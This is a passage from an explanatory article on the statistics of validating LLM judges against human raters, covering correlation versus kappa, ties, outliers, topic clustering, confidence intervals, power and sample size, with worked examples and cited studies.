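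All three fall when the judge is biased, compresses the scale or puts reports in the wrong order, so a low value doesn't show which problem caused it. The generous and erratic judges both have an alpha of 0.64, even though subtracting two points from each of the generous judge's scores would give perfect agreement and no adjustment of the scale would fix the erratic judge's scores. It is therefore best to publish a measure of order together with the mean bias and the spread of each set of scores.

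The main measure should depend on what the judge will be used for. If the judge will rank systems, the main measure should be agreement with human raters on the order of the systems' average scores. If reports must reach a pass mark, the most useful figures are the number of reports the judge wrongly passes, the number it wrongly fails, and its mean bias. If the judge will pick the best of several drafts, pairwise agreement on drafts of the same report is closest to the task.

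### Correlation and kappa in published checks

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judge's Verdict* that correlation is not enough to validate a judge. They had 54 LLMs score 1,994 answers to factual questions by comparing each with a reference answer. Three trained annotators had scored the same answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. To pass, a judge needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score. Its average kappa with the individual annotators also had to be no more than one standard deviation below the annotators' average kappa with one another, which was 0.801. Of the 54 judges, 36 passed the correlation test, and 27 of those also passed the kappa test. GPT-4o passed the first with a correlation of 0.82 but failed the second with a kappa of 0.73.

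The paper illustrates the problem with a hypothetical judge that is too harsh by 0.3 points and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. Among the 54 real judges, however, every one with a correlation of 0.80 or more had a kappa of at least 0.70, and the five with the highest correlations also had the five highest kappas. The standard deviation in the kappa test comes from only three pairs of annotators, so the pass threshold is somewhat uncertain. Judges also have much less room to differ in strictness on a three-level scale with a reference answer than when they score overall quality from 1 to 10.

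Four judges agreed with the annotators clearly better than the annotators agreed with one another. Han and colleagues call these judges "super-consistent" and leave open whether they are more reliable than people or miss subtleties that people disagree about. Noise alone may explain the higher agreement, because a comparison between two people includes noise from both, while a steady judge adds little noise to a comparison with a person.

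*LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of measure can change which judge looks better. It compared six LLM judges with human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 4, for a legal research service. LLaMA 2 70B gave the same score as the human only 26% of the time, with a kappa of 0.07 and an alpha of 0.32, but its Spearman correlation was 0.68, second only to GPT-4o's 0.73. Claude 3 Opus had better exact agreement (40%), kappa (0.21) and alpha (0.43), but a lower Spearman correlation (0.64). LLaMA probably ranked items in roughly the same order as the humans but used the scale differently. It would be a reasonable choice for ranking, but its scores would need adjusting before they were used with a pass mark.

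The gap between alpha and Spearman's coefficient can thus help show why a judge disagrees with other raters. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for AI in the German public sector, used this gap to examine agreement among three LLM judges. When they rated whether answers stayed on topic, alpha was 0.55 and the average Spearman correlation was 0.57. Since the two were nearly equal, *MÖVE* concluded that the judges' low agreement was not merely due to differences in strictness.

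### What 0.40 means for a pair of reports

The earlier figure of 63% of pairs in the same order comes from a formula that converts a correlation to pairwise agreement. Suppose the panel means and the judge's scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, which means that both are bell-shaped and that a plot of one against the other forms an oval cloud. For two reports picked at random, the difference between their panel means and the difference between their judge scores then also have a correlation of *r*. The judge and the panel agree on the order if both differences have the same sign, and the probability of that is

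$$P(\text{same order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

with the arcsine in radians. For *r* = 0.40, the arcsine is 0.41, and the formula gives 0.50 + 0.13 = 0.63.

| Pearson correlation | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 56% |
| 0.40 | 0.26 | 63% |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 70% |
| 0.80 | 0.59 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 86% |

Kendall's coefficient is well below Pearson's for the same data, so a judge with a τ of 0.26 may agree with human raters as well as one with an *r* of 0.40. Readers often misread the literature by comparing the two numbers directly.

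The reliability ceiling in the running example is 0.82, so even a perfect judge would put only about 80% of pairs in the same order as this panel. One more human rater, with an expected correlation of 0.52 with the panel mean, would match the panel's order on about 67%. The judge's 63% should be compared with these figures rather than with 100%.

The 63% is also an average over easy and hard pairs. Under the same model, the judge agrees with the panel about which report is better in 55% of pairs whose panel means are half a point apart, 60% of pairs one point apart and 78% of pairs three points apart. An organisation that mostly compares reports of similar quality will see less than 63% agreement.

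### Ties and scores near the top of the scale

The formula assumes that scores never tie, but judges that use whole numbers produce many ties. If a judge gives five of the twenty reports a 6, ten a 7 and five an 8, then 65 of the 190 pairs are tied. Suppose it gets 80 of the other 125 pairs right. Its pairwise agreement is 64% if ties are left out, 59% if each tie counts as half right, and 42% if ties count as wrong. Counting ties as half right is fairest when the user would break a tie at random. A paper that gives only one of these figures should say how it counted ties.

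*Ties Matter* (2023), a study of how to test automatic scores for translations, found that the treatment of ties can change which evaluator looks best. Under τ-b, a version of Kendall's coefficient that adjusts for ties, the evaluators that produced the most ties ranked highest. Another version counts every tie as an error, which biases it against those evaluators. The paper proposes giving credit for a tie when the humans also tied, and treating scores closer than some threshold as tied. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) adopted this method because 56% of its human comparisons were ties. The method makes sense when a human tie means that two texts are about equally good. But in the running example, an exact tie between two reports is often an accident, because the panel means move in steps of a third of a point.

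A finer scale doesn't necessarily prevent ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100 and compared its scores with reference scores that came with the dataset. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and 67% of the comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties. It agreed with the reference on 68% of the pairs without a tie, but on only 55% of all pairs when ties were counted as coin flips. Much of the missing information could be recovered by showing GPT-5 both answers and making it choose the better one. It chose correctly in 79% of the pairs that its separate scores had left tied.

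Ties may also explain some odd figures in *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI systems that write investment reports. Eight finance experts rated 32 reports, four for each of eight companies, and at least two experts rated each report. The experts and three LLM judges used a four-point scale, from poor to excellent, to rate comprehensiveness, coherence, quality of assumptions and analytical depth.

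| Judge | Pairwise agreement | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Haque and colleagues define pairwise agreement as the share of report pairs on which the human and LLM gradings matched. Without ties, a judge that orders pairs by coin toss would get 50%, yet Claude Sonnet 4 got 31% despite a positive correlation. Gemini's correlation of 0.61 would imply about 71% under the normal model, but it got 54%. With only four possible scores, many pairs tie, and if a tie by only one side counts as a mismatch, random guessing scores well below 50%. GPT-5 comes first on every measure, but its lead over Gemini is 26 percentage points on pairwise agreement and 0.06 on another measure, so its 80% pairwise agreement is weak evidence that it is a far better judge of order.

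Scores near the top of the scale cause a different problem. Suppose the panel passes 18 of the twenty reports and the judge also passes 18, but they reject different ones. They agree on 16 reports, or 80%. Two raters who each pass 90% at random would agree on 82%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18 = −0.11. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large test of LLM judges, calls the difference between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation". The low kappa is informative here because the judge missed both bad reports, but it also depends heavily on single reports. If the judge had caught one of the two and wrongly rejected one other, kappa would have been 0.44.

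Pradhan and colleagues recommend Gwet's AC2 for such lopsided scores because its estimate of chance agreement is less affected by how common each score is. In the pass-or-fail example, Gwet's coefficient would be 0.76 for a judge that caught neither of the bad reports, which would mislead anyone who wants the judge to find them. With so few failures, a list of the reports each side rejected is more useful than any coefficient.

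### How three bad reports produce a high correlation

A few very bad reports can greatly raise Pearson's coefficient. Suppose 17 of the twenty reports are competent. For these, the panel means and the judge's scores both average 7 with a variance of 1, but the two are unrelated, so the judge can't tell a good report from an adequate one. The other three reports are terrible, and both the panel and the judge give each of them a 2.

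The terrible reports are 15% of the sample and five points below the others. The gap between the two groups adds 0.15 × 0.85 × 5² = 3.19 to the variance of the panel means, to the variance of the judge's scores and to their covariance. The variation among the competent reports adds 0.85 to each variance and nothing to the covariance. The correlation is therefore

$$r = \frac{3.19}{3.19 + 0.85} = 0.79$$

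A single terrible report would be enough to produce a Pearson correlation of 0.56. Measures based on order are much less affected. With three terrible reports, the Spearman correlation is about 0.38 and pairwise agreement is about 64% among untied pairs. A large gap between the Pearson and Spearman correlations is a reason to plot the scores, though with twenty reports plotting is worthwhile in any case.

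The agreement of 0.79 is correct, but this judge would be very good at catching terrible reports and worthless for comparing competent ones. The remedy is to recalculate agreement on the kind of reports the judge will score and publish both figures.

Machine translation researchers met the same problem when comparing automatic scores with human ratings of whole translation systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) examined BLEU, a score based on word overlap with a reference translation. For translation from English to Kazakh, BLEU's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.85 to 0.58 without the outlier systems. Removing outliers raised the correlation for some other language pairs.

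### Pooled, within-topic and system-level agreement

Groups of reports can have the same effect as a few bad ones. Suppose the twenty reports come from four teams of analysts who each wrote about the same five topics. The organisation could correlate the judge's scores with the panel means in four ways:

- Pooled: all twenty reports together.
- Within topic: the four reports on each topic, averaged over the five topics.
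- Within system: the five reports by each team, averaged over the four teams.
- System-level: the four teams' average scores.

Suppose four teams have average scores of 4, 5, 7 and 8 from both the panel and the judge. Within each team, the panel's scores and the judge's scores each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with each other. The variance between the teams is 2.5, so the pooled correlation is 2.5 / 3.5 = 0.71. The system-level correlation is 1.00 and the within-system correlation is 0. This judge ranks the teams exactly as the panel does, but it can't help a team decide which of its own reports to publish.

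The pooled correlation can also be too low. If the judge marks down every report on an unfamiliar topic by three points, the pooled correlation drops even when the judge ranks the reports on each topic well.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, combined these four groupings with Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients to make 12 measures. They applied these to 32 automatic evaluators, 18 of which were LLM judges with various models and settings. On the SummEval news summaries, no two measures ranked the evaluators the same way, and rankings differed more between groupings than between coefficients. Across the datasets, the pooled Pearson correlation was best at telling evaluators apart and gave the most similar rankings on two halves of the data. That is a good reason to use it for comparing evaluators on a fixed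 dataset, but not for assessing a judge that will choose among drafts, since differences between topics are also very repeatable.

In Landesberg's data, the pooled correlation was 0.47 and the correlation within prompts was 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Some prompts got better answers than others, and the two sets of scores largely agreed on which. That agreement doesn't help to pick the best answer to a given prompt. Even the within-prompt correlation may be higher than it would be among drafts by one writer, because the answers to each prompt came from different models or settings.

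An organisation can test for this by asking the judge to score each report from its topic alone. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes "sentinel" evaluators for machine translation, including one that scores a translation from the source text alone. That evaluator gives every translation of a passage the same score, so a good measure of agreement should rank it low. If the topic-only scores for reports have a pooled correlation of 0.30 with the panel means, much of the 0.40 the judge gets when it reads the reports may come from the topics.

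With only four reports per topic, a within-topic correlation is very noisy. It is better to count the pairs of reports that the judge and the raters put in the same order. Each topic has six pairs, which makes 30 in all. The system-level comparison has only six pairs of teams, so a judge could get them all right by luck.

### Why averages agree better than single scores

System-level correlations are usually much higher than report-level ones, because averaging cancels much of the noise in both sets of scores. Researchers knew about this gap well before LLM judges existed. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) notes that BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 for the average scores of systems translating into English, but below 0.5 for single segments of text.

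Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, measured how well modern LLM judges agree with people on both single responses and model averages. The ratings covered behaviors such as caution and verbosity, not quality. A pool of 151 people rated 300 responses from 25 models, usually with two or more ratings per response, and three LLM judges rated the same responses. For single responses, the correlation between the average human rating and the judges' combined rating ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. For the averages of the 25 models, it ranged from 0.38 for deference to 0.78 for guardedness.

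These figures are probably somewhat high, because Contreras selected the 300 responses partly by the judges' scores, to cover the whole range of scores. The judges also rated 2,200 other responses that no person had rated. When these were included in the judges' averages, the correlation for guardedness fell from 0.78 to 0.63. The 95% confidence interval for the lower figure is wide, from 0.18 to 0.84, because there were only 25 models.

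The largest study of this kind, *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations* (Thelwall, 2025), covers 107,212 academic articles. In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment, experts score the best work of British university departments from one to four stars. The scores of individual papers from the 2021 REF no longer exist, so Thelwall gave each article the average score of its department's articles. ChatGPT scored each article five times from its title and abstract. The Spearman correlation between ChatGPT's average score and the departmental average was 0.42 over all articles and positive in 33 of 34 fields.

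The match with the running example's 0.40 is misleading because all articles from a department have the same human score here, so even a perfect judge of single articles would have a correlation well below 1. Thelwall could calculate this maximum for each field because of earlier access to the individual scores. In one field, ChatGPT's correlation exceeded the maximum, which should be impossible for a judge that only recognises good articles. This suggests that ChatGPT partly recognises the kind of work that strong departments do. In another field, the correlation was about 0.2, while an earlier test on 51 articles with individual scores had found 0.66. Thelwall attributes the difference partly to averaging scores by department and perhaps partly to a wider range of quality among the 51 articles.

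When both sets of scores are departmental averages, the correlations are much higher. *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* (Thelwall, 2026) reports correlations of up to 0.905 for ChatGPT-5 mini, which outperformed citation rates in 31 of the 34 fields. This is strong evidence that an LLM can help rank departments in some fields, but not that ChatGPT can grade one article from its abstract, because testing that would require scores for individual articles, which are missing.

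### Reports with more than one defensible score

All these measures treat the panel's score as the right answer. For some reports, a careful rater may find several scores reasonable but must still write down one. The disputed answers in the Thai bar exam study had a panel mean of around 5, far from any of the three examiners' scores, yet a judge that gave a 5 would have a low mean absolute error.

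Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied what happens when more than one label is reasonable and people and LLMs choose between them differently. Suppose 30% of raters think both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable labels for a comment. If these raters usually choose "not toxic" and the judge usually chooses "toxic", they will seem to disagree, although they see the comment in the same way. Conversely, a judge with different views may look good because it happens to break ties as people do.

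The researchers proved that forced choices alone aren't enough to determine which options raters found reasonable, unless the instructions cover every such case, for example with a "maybe" option. They therefore ask raters and judges to mark every option they consider reasonable. For each option, the researchers compare the share of human raters who included it with the judge's probability of including it.

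Guerdan and colleagues tested eight LLMs on 11 rating tasks. In the task on toxic comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first by the usual method and Mistral Small ranked seventh. With the sets of reasonable labels as the standard, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% less consistent with human decisions. This difference was among the largest they found. The method based on reasonable labels only covers scales with a fixed set of options, and they did not test it on long reports.

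A scale from 1 to 10 has too many options to mark one by one, so each rater can instead give a score and the lowest and highest scores they would accept from a colleague. If a rater gives a report a 6 but would accept anything from 5 to 8, a judge's score of 8 is acceptable to that rater. The organisation can then count how often the judge's score falls outside the raters' ranges, and compare this with how often one rater's score falls outside the ranges of the other two. Wide ranges on many reports would mean that the rubric needs work before any measure of agreement can show much about the judge.

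## What a correlation on twenty reports shows

The correlation of 0.40 in the running example comes from one set of twenty reports. Another twenty from the same organisation would give a different figure, even with the same judge and raters.

With so few reports, a single one can change the result a lot. Suppose the correlation across all twenty is 0.40, and the panel and the judge both score one report two standard deviations above their averages. Leaving out that report lowers the correlation to 0.24. If the panel scores the report two standard deviations above its average but the judge scores it two below, leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.77. Recalculating the correlation twenty times, leaving out a different report each time, would show whether the result depends on one of them.

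*At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* (Schönbrodt and Perugini, 2013) gives an example from an online study. The correlation between two questionnaire scales, hope of power and fear of losing control, was 0.69 after the first 20 participants and 0.26 after all 274. Both correlations were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

### Fisher's interval for 0.40

Sample correlations scatter unevenly around the true value. They can't go above 1, so a true correlation of 0.40 leaves more room for errors below it than above it. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a transformation that makes the scatter roughly symmetrical, and about equally wide whatever the true correlation is:

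$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

For *r* = 0.40, z is half the natural logarithm of 1.40 / 0.60, which is 0.424. The standard error of z depends only on the number of reports:

$$SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{17}} = 0.243$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here 0.475, so z runs from −0.052 to 0.899. The last step converts both ends back to correlations:

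$$r = \frac{e^{2z}-1}{e^{2z}+1}$$

This gives an interval from −0.05 to 0.72. The same steps give the other rows of this table.

| Observed correlation | Reports | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20 | −0.05 to 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 | 0.005 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 0.22 to 0.55 | < 0.001 |

The twenty reports are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.05 to 0.72. A judge at the low end would be useless, while one at the high end would be not far below the reliability ceiling of 0.82 and would predict the panel mean much better than another human rater, whose expected correlation is 0.52. The judge could order anywhere from 48% to 75% of pairs of reports the same way the panel does.

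Values in the middle of the interval fit the data better than values at the ends. A 50% interval, calculated the same way, runs from 0.25 to 0.53. So 0.40 is still the best single guess from these data alone, but it is a poor basis for planning.

Fisher's method assumes that both sets of scores are bell-shaped. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, cite older advice to use it for Pearson's coefficient only with 25 or more items. They also warn that heavy-tailed distributions can seriously distort it. A sample of twenty reports that includes a few terrible ones is below that minimum and has a heavy tail, so its confidence interval is only a rough guide.

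### Spearman and bootstrap intervals

Spearman's coefficient is less sensitive to outliers, but its interval is slightly wider. Bonett and Wright recommend the same calculation with a larger standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho^2/2}{n-3}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.08}{17}} = 0.252$$

For a Spearman correlation of 0.40 on twenty reports, the 95% confidence interval is −0.07 to 0.72. When Bonett and Wright simulated samples of twenty with true correlations of 0.3 and 0.5, their intervals contained the true value 95.3% and 95.6% of the time. However, the simulated scores had no ties.

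Many papers use the bootstrap instead. A computer draws twenty reports at random from the original twenty, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the correlation for that sample. It repeats both steps thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the correlations as the interval.

The bootstrap works without bell-shaped scores, but only if the sample resembles the population. In the earlier example with one terrible report, the Pearson correlation was 0.56 although the judge and the panel disagreed completely about the order of the others. About 36% of bootstrap draws would leave that report out and produce a correlation near zero. Bootstrap draws also can't include a terrible report if the original twenty had none.

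DelosReyes and Padilla (2021), in *Estimation of Correlation Confidence Intervals Via the Bootstrap*, found that bootstrap intervals performed acceptably if one of the two variables was normally distributed or the sample was larger than 200. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, because most versions were too narrow in its simulations, which covered averages and differences between averages but not correlations.

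The bootstrap may be the better choice in one case, when scores fall into a few ordered categories, as a judge's whole-number scores do. Ruscio (2008), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Spearman’s Rank Correlation with Ordinal Data*, found that formula-based intervals became less accurate on such data and that bootstrap intervals were usually as good or better. A bootstrap interval for Spearman's coefficient is therefore defensible on twenty reports, but one for Pearson's coefficient deserves suspicion if it is much narrower than Fisher's.

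### What a significant result rules out

The p-value of 0.08 means that a judge whose scores were unrelated to the panel's would get a correlation at least this far from zero, in either direction, about 8% of the time. The result is not significant at the usual 5% threshold. The judge may still be useful, since the interval also contains many values that would indicate good agreement.

A correlation on twenty reports can be statistically significant even if the judge barely agrees with the panel. With a correlation of 0.50, the organisation could announce that the judge "significantly correlates with human ratings" (p = 0.02). But the interval starts at 0.07, and a judge with a true correlation of 0.07 puts only about 52% of pairs in the panel's order. The test rejects only a correlation of exactly zero, which hardly anyone expected from a language model.

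To find out whether the judge is good enough for its job, the organisation can compare the correlation with a more useful standard than zero. Suppose a judge that sees only the topic of each report correlates at 0.30 with the panel. To show that reading the reports adds something, the lower end of the interval has to be above 0.30, which requires an observed correlation of at least 0.66. To show that the judge beats another human rater, whose expected correlation with the panel is 0.52, the observed correlation has to be at least 0.78. Even a perfect judge would be expected to reach only 0.82. Both calculations treat the standard as exactly known, but a standard estimated from the same twenty reports is uncertain too.

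### Power and exaggerated correlations

With twenty reports, a correlation must reach 0.444 to be significant at the 5% level. If the judge's true correlation is 0.40, as it appears to be in the example, the observed correlation will reach 0.444 only about 42% of the time. This percentage is the power of the test.

The number of reports needed for 80% power is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{z}\right)^2 + 3 = \left(\frac{2.80}{0.424}\right)^2 + 3 \approx 47$$

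where 0.84 is the normal value that corresponds to 80%. Schönbrodt and Perugini give 46. There is also a rule of thumb in MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required for tests*, from a research unit in Cambridge: dividing 8 by the squared correlation gives a sample with at least 80% power. For 0.40 that is 50 reports. All these figures concern the test against zero.

Low power also makes published results look better than they should. If researchers publish only significant correlations, every published correlation from twenty reports is at least 0.444 in size, whatever the true values are. The next table shows this effect for judges of different quality.

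| True correlation | Chance of a significant result | Average correlation among significant positive results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 13% | 0.53 |
| 0.40 | 42% | 0.57 |
| 0.60 | 82% | 0.64 |

Judges with true correlations of 0.20 and 0.40 would have nearly the same published correlations, 0.53 and 0.57. The weaker judge reaches significance less often, but readers don't see the unpublished attempts. A reader therefore can't tell much about how good a judge is from a correlation of 0.55 on twenty reports, unless the researchers committed to publishing the result before they knew it.

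The same thing can happen inside an organisation. If it checks a new judge every few months and adopts the first with a significant correlation, that judge will usually do worse in practice than it did in the check.

### Picking the best of several judges

Organisations rarely test only one judge. They may try ten prompts on the same twenty reports and keep the one with the highest correlation. If all ten have a true correlation of 0.40, some will still do better than others on these reports by luck, and the measured correlation of the chosen prompt will be too high.

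How much better depends on how similar the judges' scores are. The table gives the approximate average of the highest correlation observed, assuming that scores from ten prompts for one model correlate at 0.70 with one another and that scores from different models correlate at 0.40.

| Judges tried | Different prompts, same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
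| 20 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

On new reports, the winning prompt's expected correlation would drop back to 0.40. Fisher's interval doesn't account for this drop. For an observed correlation of 0.56, it runs from 0.16 to 0.80 whether the organisation tried one prompt or ten.

Trying many judges can make a useless one look good. A judge whose scores are unrelated to the panel's has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant positive correlation. If ten such judges score independently, the chance that at least one shows such a correlation is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. If the ten are similar prompts whose scores correlate with each other at 0.70, the chance is about 11%.

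*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* illustrates the same problem with real data on prompts that classify customer support tickets, rather than on judges. A developer compares eight prompts on 20 tickets and picks the most accurate. In 43% of 5,000 random draws of 20 tickets from a set of 120, the chosen prompt was not the best on the full set. With intervals adjusted for the number of comparisons, even the worst prompt could be ruled out in only 3% of draws of 20 tickets, compared with 97% of draws of 80.

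Informal changes count as attempts too. If someone reads the reports on which the judge and the panel disagree, rewrites the prompt and runs the check again, the new correlation is partly a result of fitting the prompt to those twenty reports. The paper compares this to p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

### How many reports would be enough

If one paper finds a correlation of 0.40 on twenty reports and another finds 0.60 on a different twenty, the difference is too small to show that the second judge is better. In z units, the difference is 0.693 − 0.424 = 0.269. Its standard error is √(1/17 + 1/17) = 0.343, so the difference is only 0.79 standard errors (p = 0.43). Each paper would need about 220 reports for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

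Comparing two judges takes fewer reports if both score the same ones, because an unusual set of reports tends to affect both correlations in the same way. Even so, twenty shared reports are far too few to choose between a judge with a correlation of 0.40 and one with 0.60. If the two judges' scores correlate at 0.70 with each other, the p-value for the difference on twenty reports falls to about 0.20, and reaching 80% power would take about 85 shared reports.

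Estimating a single correlation precisely also takes many reports. Bonett and Wright calculated how many items give a 95% interval of a chosen width. For a correlation of 0.40, their figures are:

| Margin on each side | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,086 | 1,173 |
| 0.10 | 273 | 295 |
| 0.15 | 123 | 132 |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many reports. Estimating a judge's correlation to within 0.10 would take 273 reports. At 45 minutes per reading, three raters would need more than a combined 600 hours to score them, so few organisations will ever have an estimate that precise.

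Schönbrodt and Perugini simulated samples that grew by one item at a time and recorded when the correlation came within a certain distance of the true value and stayed there. For a true correlation of 0.40 and a distance of 0.10, 80% of the samples had settled by 181 items and 95% by 342. They generally advise aiming for about 250 items, though they had in mind personality research, where correlations are typically weaker.

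An organisation can often use fewer reports because it doesn't need an exact figure. If any true correlation above 0.20 is good enough for sorting reports into a reading order, 100 reports with an observed correlation of 0.40 are sufficient, since the confidence interval starts at 0.22.

### More raters or more reports

Adding raters makes the panel means less noisy, but it doesn't show how the judge would do on other reports. The following table compares five designs, assuming the same judge and single-rater reliability (0.40) as before. The last column divides the interval by the reliability ceiling so that designs with different numbers of raters can be compared.

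| Design | Expected correlation | Chance of a significant result | Interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 reports, 3 raters | 0.40 | 42% | −0.06 to 0.88 |
| 20 reports, 6 raters | 0.44 | 49% | −0.01 to 0.82 |
| 20 reports, unlimited raters | 0.49 | 60% | 0.06 to 0.77 |
| 40 reports, 3 raters | 0.40 | 73% | 0.12 to 0.77 |
| 60 reports, 1 rater | 0.31 | 68% | 0.10 to 0.83 |

Forty reports with three raters each give a better chance of a significant result than twenty reports with any number of raters. Starting from twenty reports with three raters each, doubling the raters raises that chance only from 42% to 49%, while doubling the reports raises it to 73%. Either change brings the total to 120 ratings.

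One rater on each of sixty reports costs the same as three raters on each of twenty and is more likely to detect a real correlation. But it gives no estimate of reliability, and if the same person scores all sixty, the check measures agreement with that person's taste. Two or three raters per report are a reasonable compromise, and any remaining money is better spent on more reports.

### Twenty reports on four topics

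The calculations so far treat every report as independent evidence, which is wrong if the twenty reports cover only four topics, with five reports on each. Suppose the panel and the judge both happen to like reports on energy policy. All five energy reports then raise the correlation because of a single coincidence.

A simple approximation gives the number of independent reports that would carry the same information:

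$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,c_x c_y}$$

Here $m$ is the number of reports per topic, $c_x$ is the share of the variance in the panel means due to differences between topics, and $c_y$ is the same share for the judge's scores. The formula holds exactly when the judge's scores have no real relation to the panel's, which is the case assumed in calculating a p-value.

If topics account for half the variance in both sets of scores, the twenty reports give as much information about the correlation as 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 10 independent reports. The p-value for a correlation of 0.40 then rises from 0.08 to about 0.25, and the confidence interval widens to roughly −0.31 to 0.82. If topics account for all the variance, the twenty reports are equivalent to four independent reports, one for each topic. With the shares in Landesberg's chatbot data (74% and 81%), they would be equivalent to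 about six.

The best remedy is to pick twenty reports on twenty topics. Including several reports by one analyst causes the same problem, because they share a style that the judge and the panel may both like or dislike. If the judge will only score reports on the same four topics, the loss is smaller, since the organisation doesn't need to generalise to new ones. It should then look at agreement within each topic.

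### Two published checks with few items

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* shows that a correlation can be high even when the judge and the human raters are scoring different qualities. Five LLMs wrote one-sentence interpretations of excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Trained evaluators rated 60 of the interpretations, 12 from each LLM, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all 3,560. Claude's coherence scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the human ratings of accuracy and 0.67 with the human ratings of how well the interpretation preserved nuance.

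Both figures are well above 0.40, but they compare the average scores of the five LLMs, so each is based on only five data points. Neither is significant (p = 0.25 and 0.22). Fisher's method, which is very crude with so few points, gives an interval of −0.65 to 0.98 around 0.63. The judge's coherence scores also hardly varied. On a scale from 1 to 5, four of the five LLMs averaged between 4.994 and 5, so their order depended on thousandths of a point.

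The study correlated each of four human scores with each of five judge scores. Two of these 20 correlations were significant, both at 0.90 with p = 0.04. Chance alone would produce one significant result in 20 on average. The two also amount to one result, because the judge's scores for faithfulness and for correctness put the five LLMs in the same order. The p-value of 0.04 is an approximation that is inaccurate with so few points. Five LLMs can be ranked in 120 orders, and ten of those match or reverse the human order at least this closely, so the exact p-value is 10 / 120 = 0.083.

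The study recommends using the judge to eliminate weak LLMs rather than to choose the best one. The judge and the evaluators agreed on which two of the five LLMs were worst, but two random rankings would agree on that one time in ten.

The second check used actual research reports. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had an automated system turn research ideas into experiments and written reports, then used GPT-5.5 to decide which of two reports was better. To test this judge, they recruited 50 experts with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each expert compared one of ten pairs of reports, with five experts per pair. The judge agreed with individual experts in 68% of cases, and two experts agreed with each other in 58%.

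The judge came close to the highest agreement with a single expert that any judge could reach. If 70% of experts prefer one report in a pair, two experts picked at random agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, and even a judge that always chose the more popular report would agree with a single expert only 70% of the time. This limit is the equivalent of the reliability ceiling for pairwise choices.

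But ten pairs are a very small sample, even with 50 opinions about them. Artiles and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole pairs, and found a 95% interval of 54% to 80%. This includes the experts' 58% and extends almost to the 50% expected from chance. The true interval may be wider, since bootstrap intervals on so few items tend to be too narrow. The judge also matched the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs, but random guessing would do at least that well 5.5% of the time. The check gives some reason to think the judge is about as good as a single expert, but not enough to conclude that it is better.

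### Uses for twenty reports

Twenty reports are enough to catch a judge that fails badly. Reading its assessments will show whether it gives nearly everything a 7, ignores the second half of long reports or invents faults. A failure that affects 10% of reports has an 88% chance of appearing at least once among twenty. But a failure that appears in none of the twenty could still affect up to 14% of reports.

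A sample too small to approve a judge can still be enough to reject one. If the observed correlation is below 0.10, the upper end of the interval is below the 0.52 expected of another human rater. An organisation that wants a judge as good as a person can then reject this one without paying for a larger check.

The twenty reports can also serve as a pilot to show how long a reading takes, whether the raters understand the rubric and roughly how much they disagree. They can help in planning a system in which people and a judge share the work. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats human ratings as the standard and uses the judge's scores to reduce the number of human reviews needed. Its formula requires a pilot estimate of R², the share of the variance in human ratings that the judge's scores account for, and even a modest R² saves some reviews. Here the estimate is 0.16,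 but the interval for the correlation implies anything from 0 to 0.51, so it would be prudent to plan for a small saving. If the pilot leads to changes in the prompt or the rubric, the main check needs new reports.

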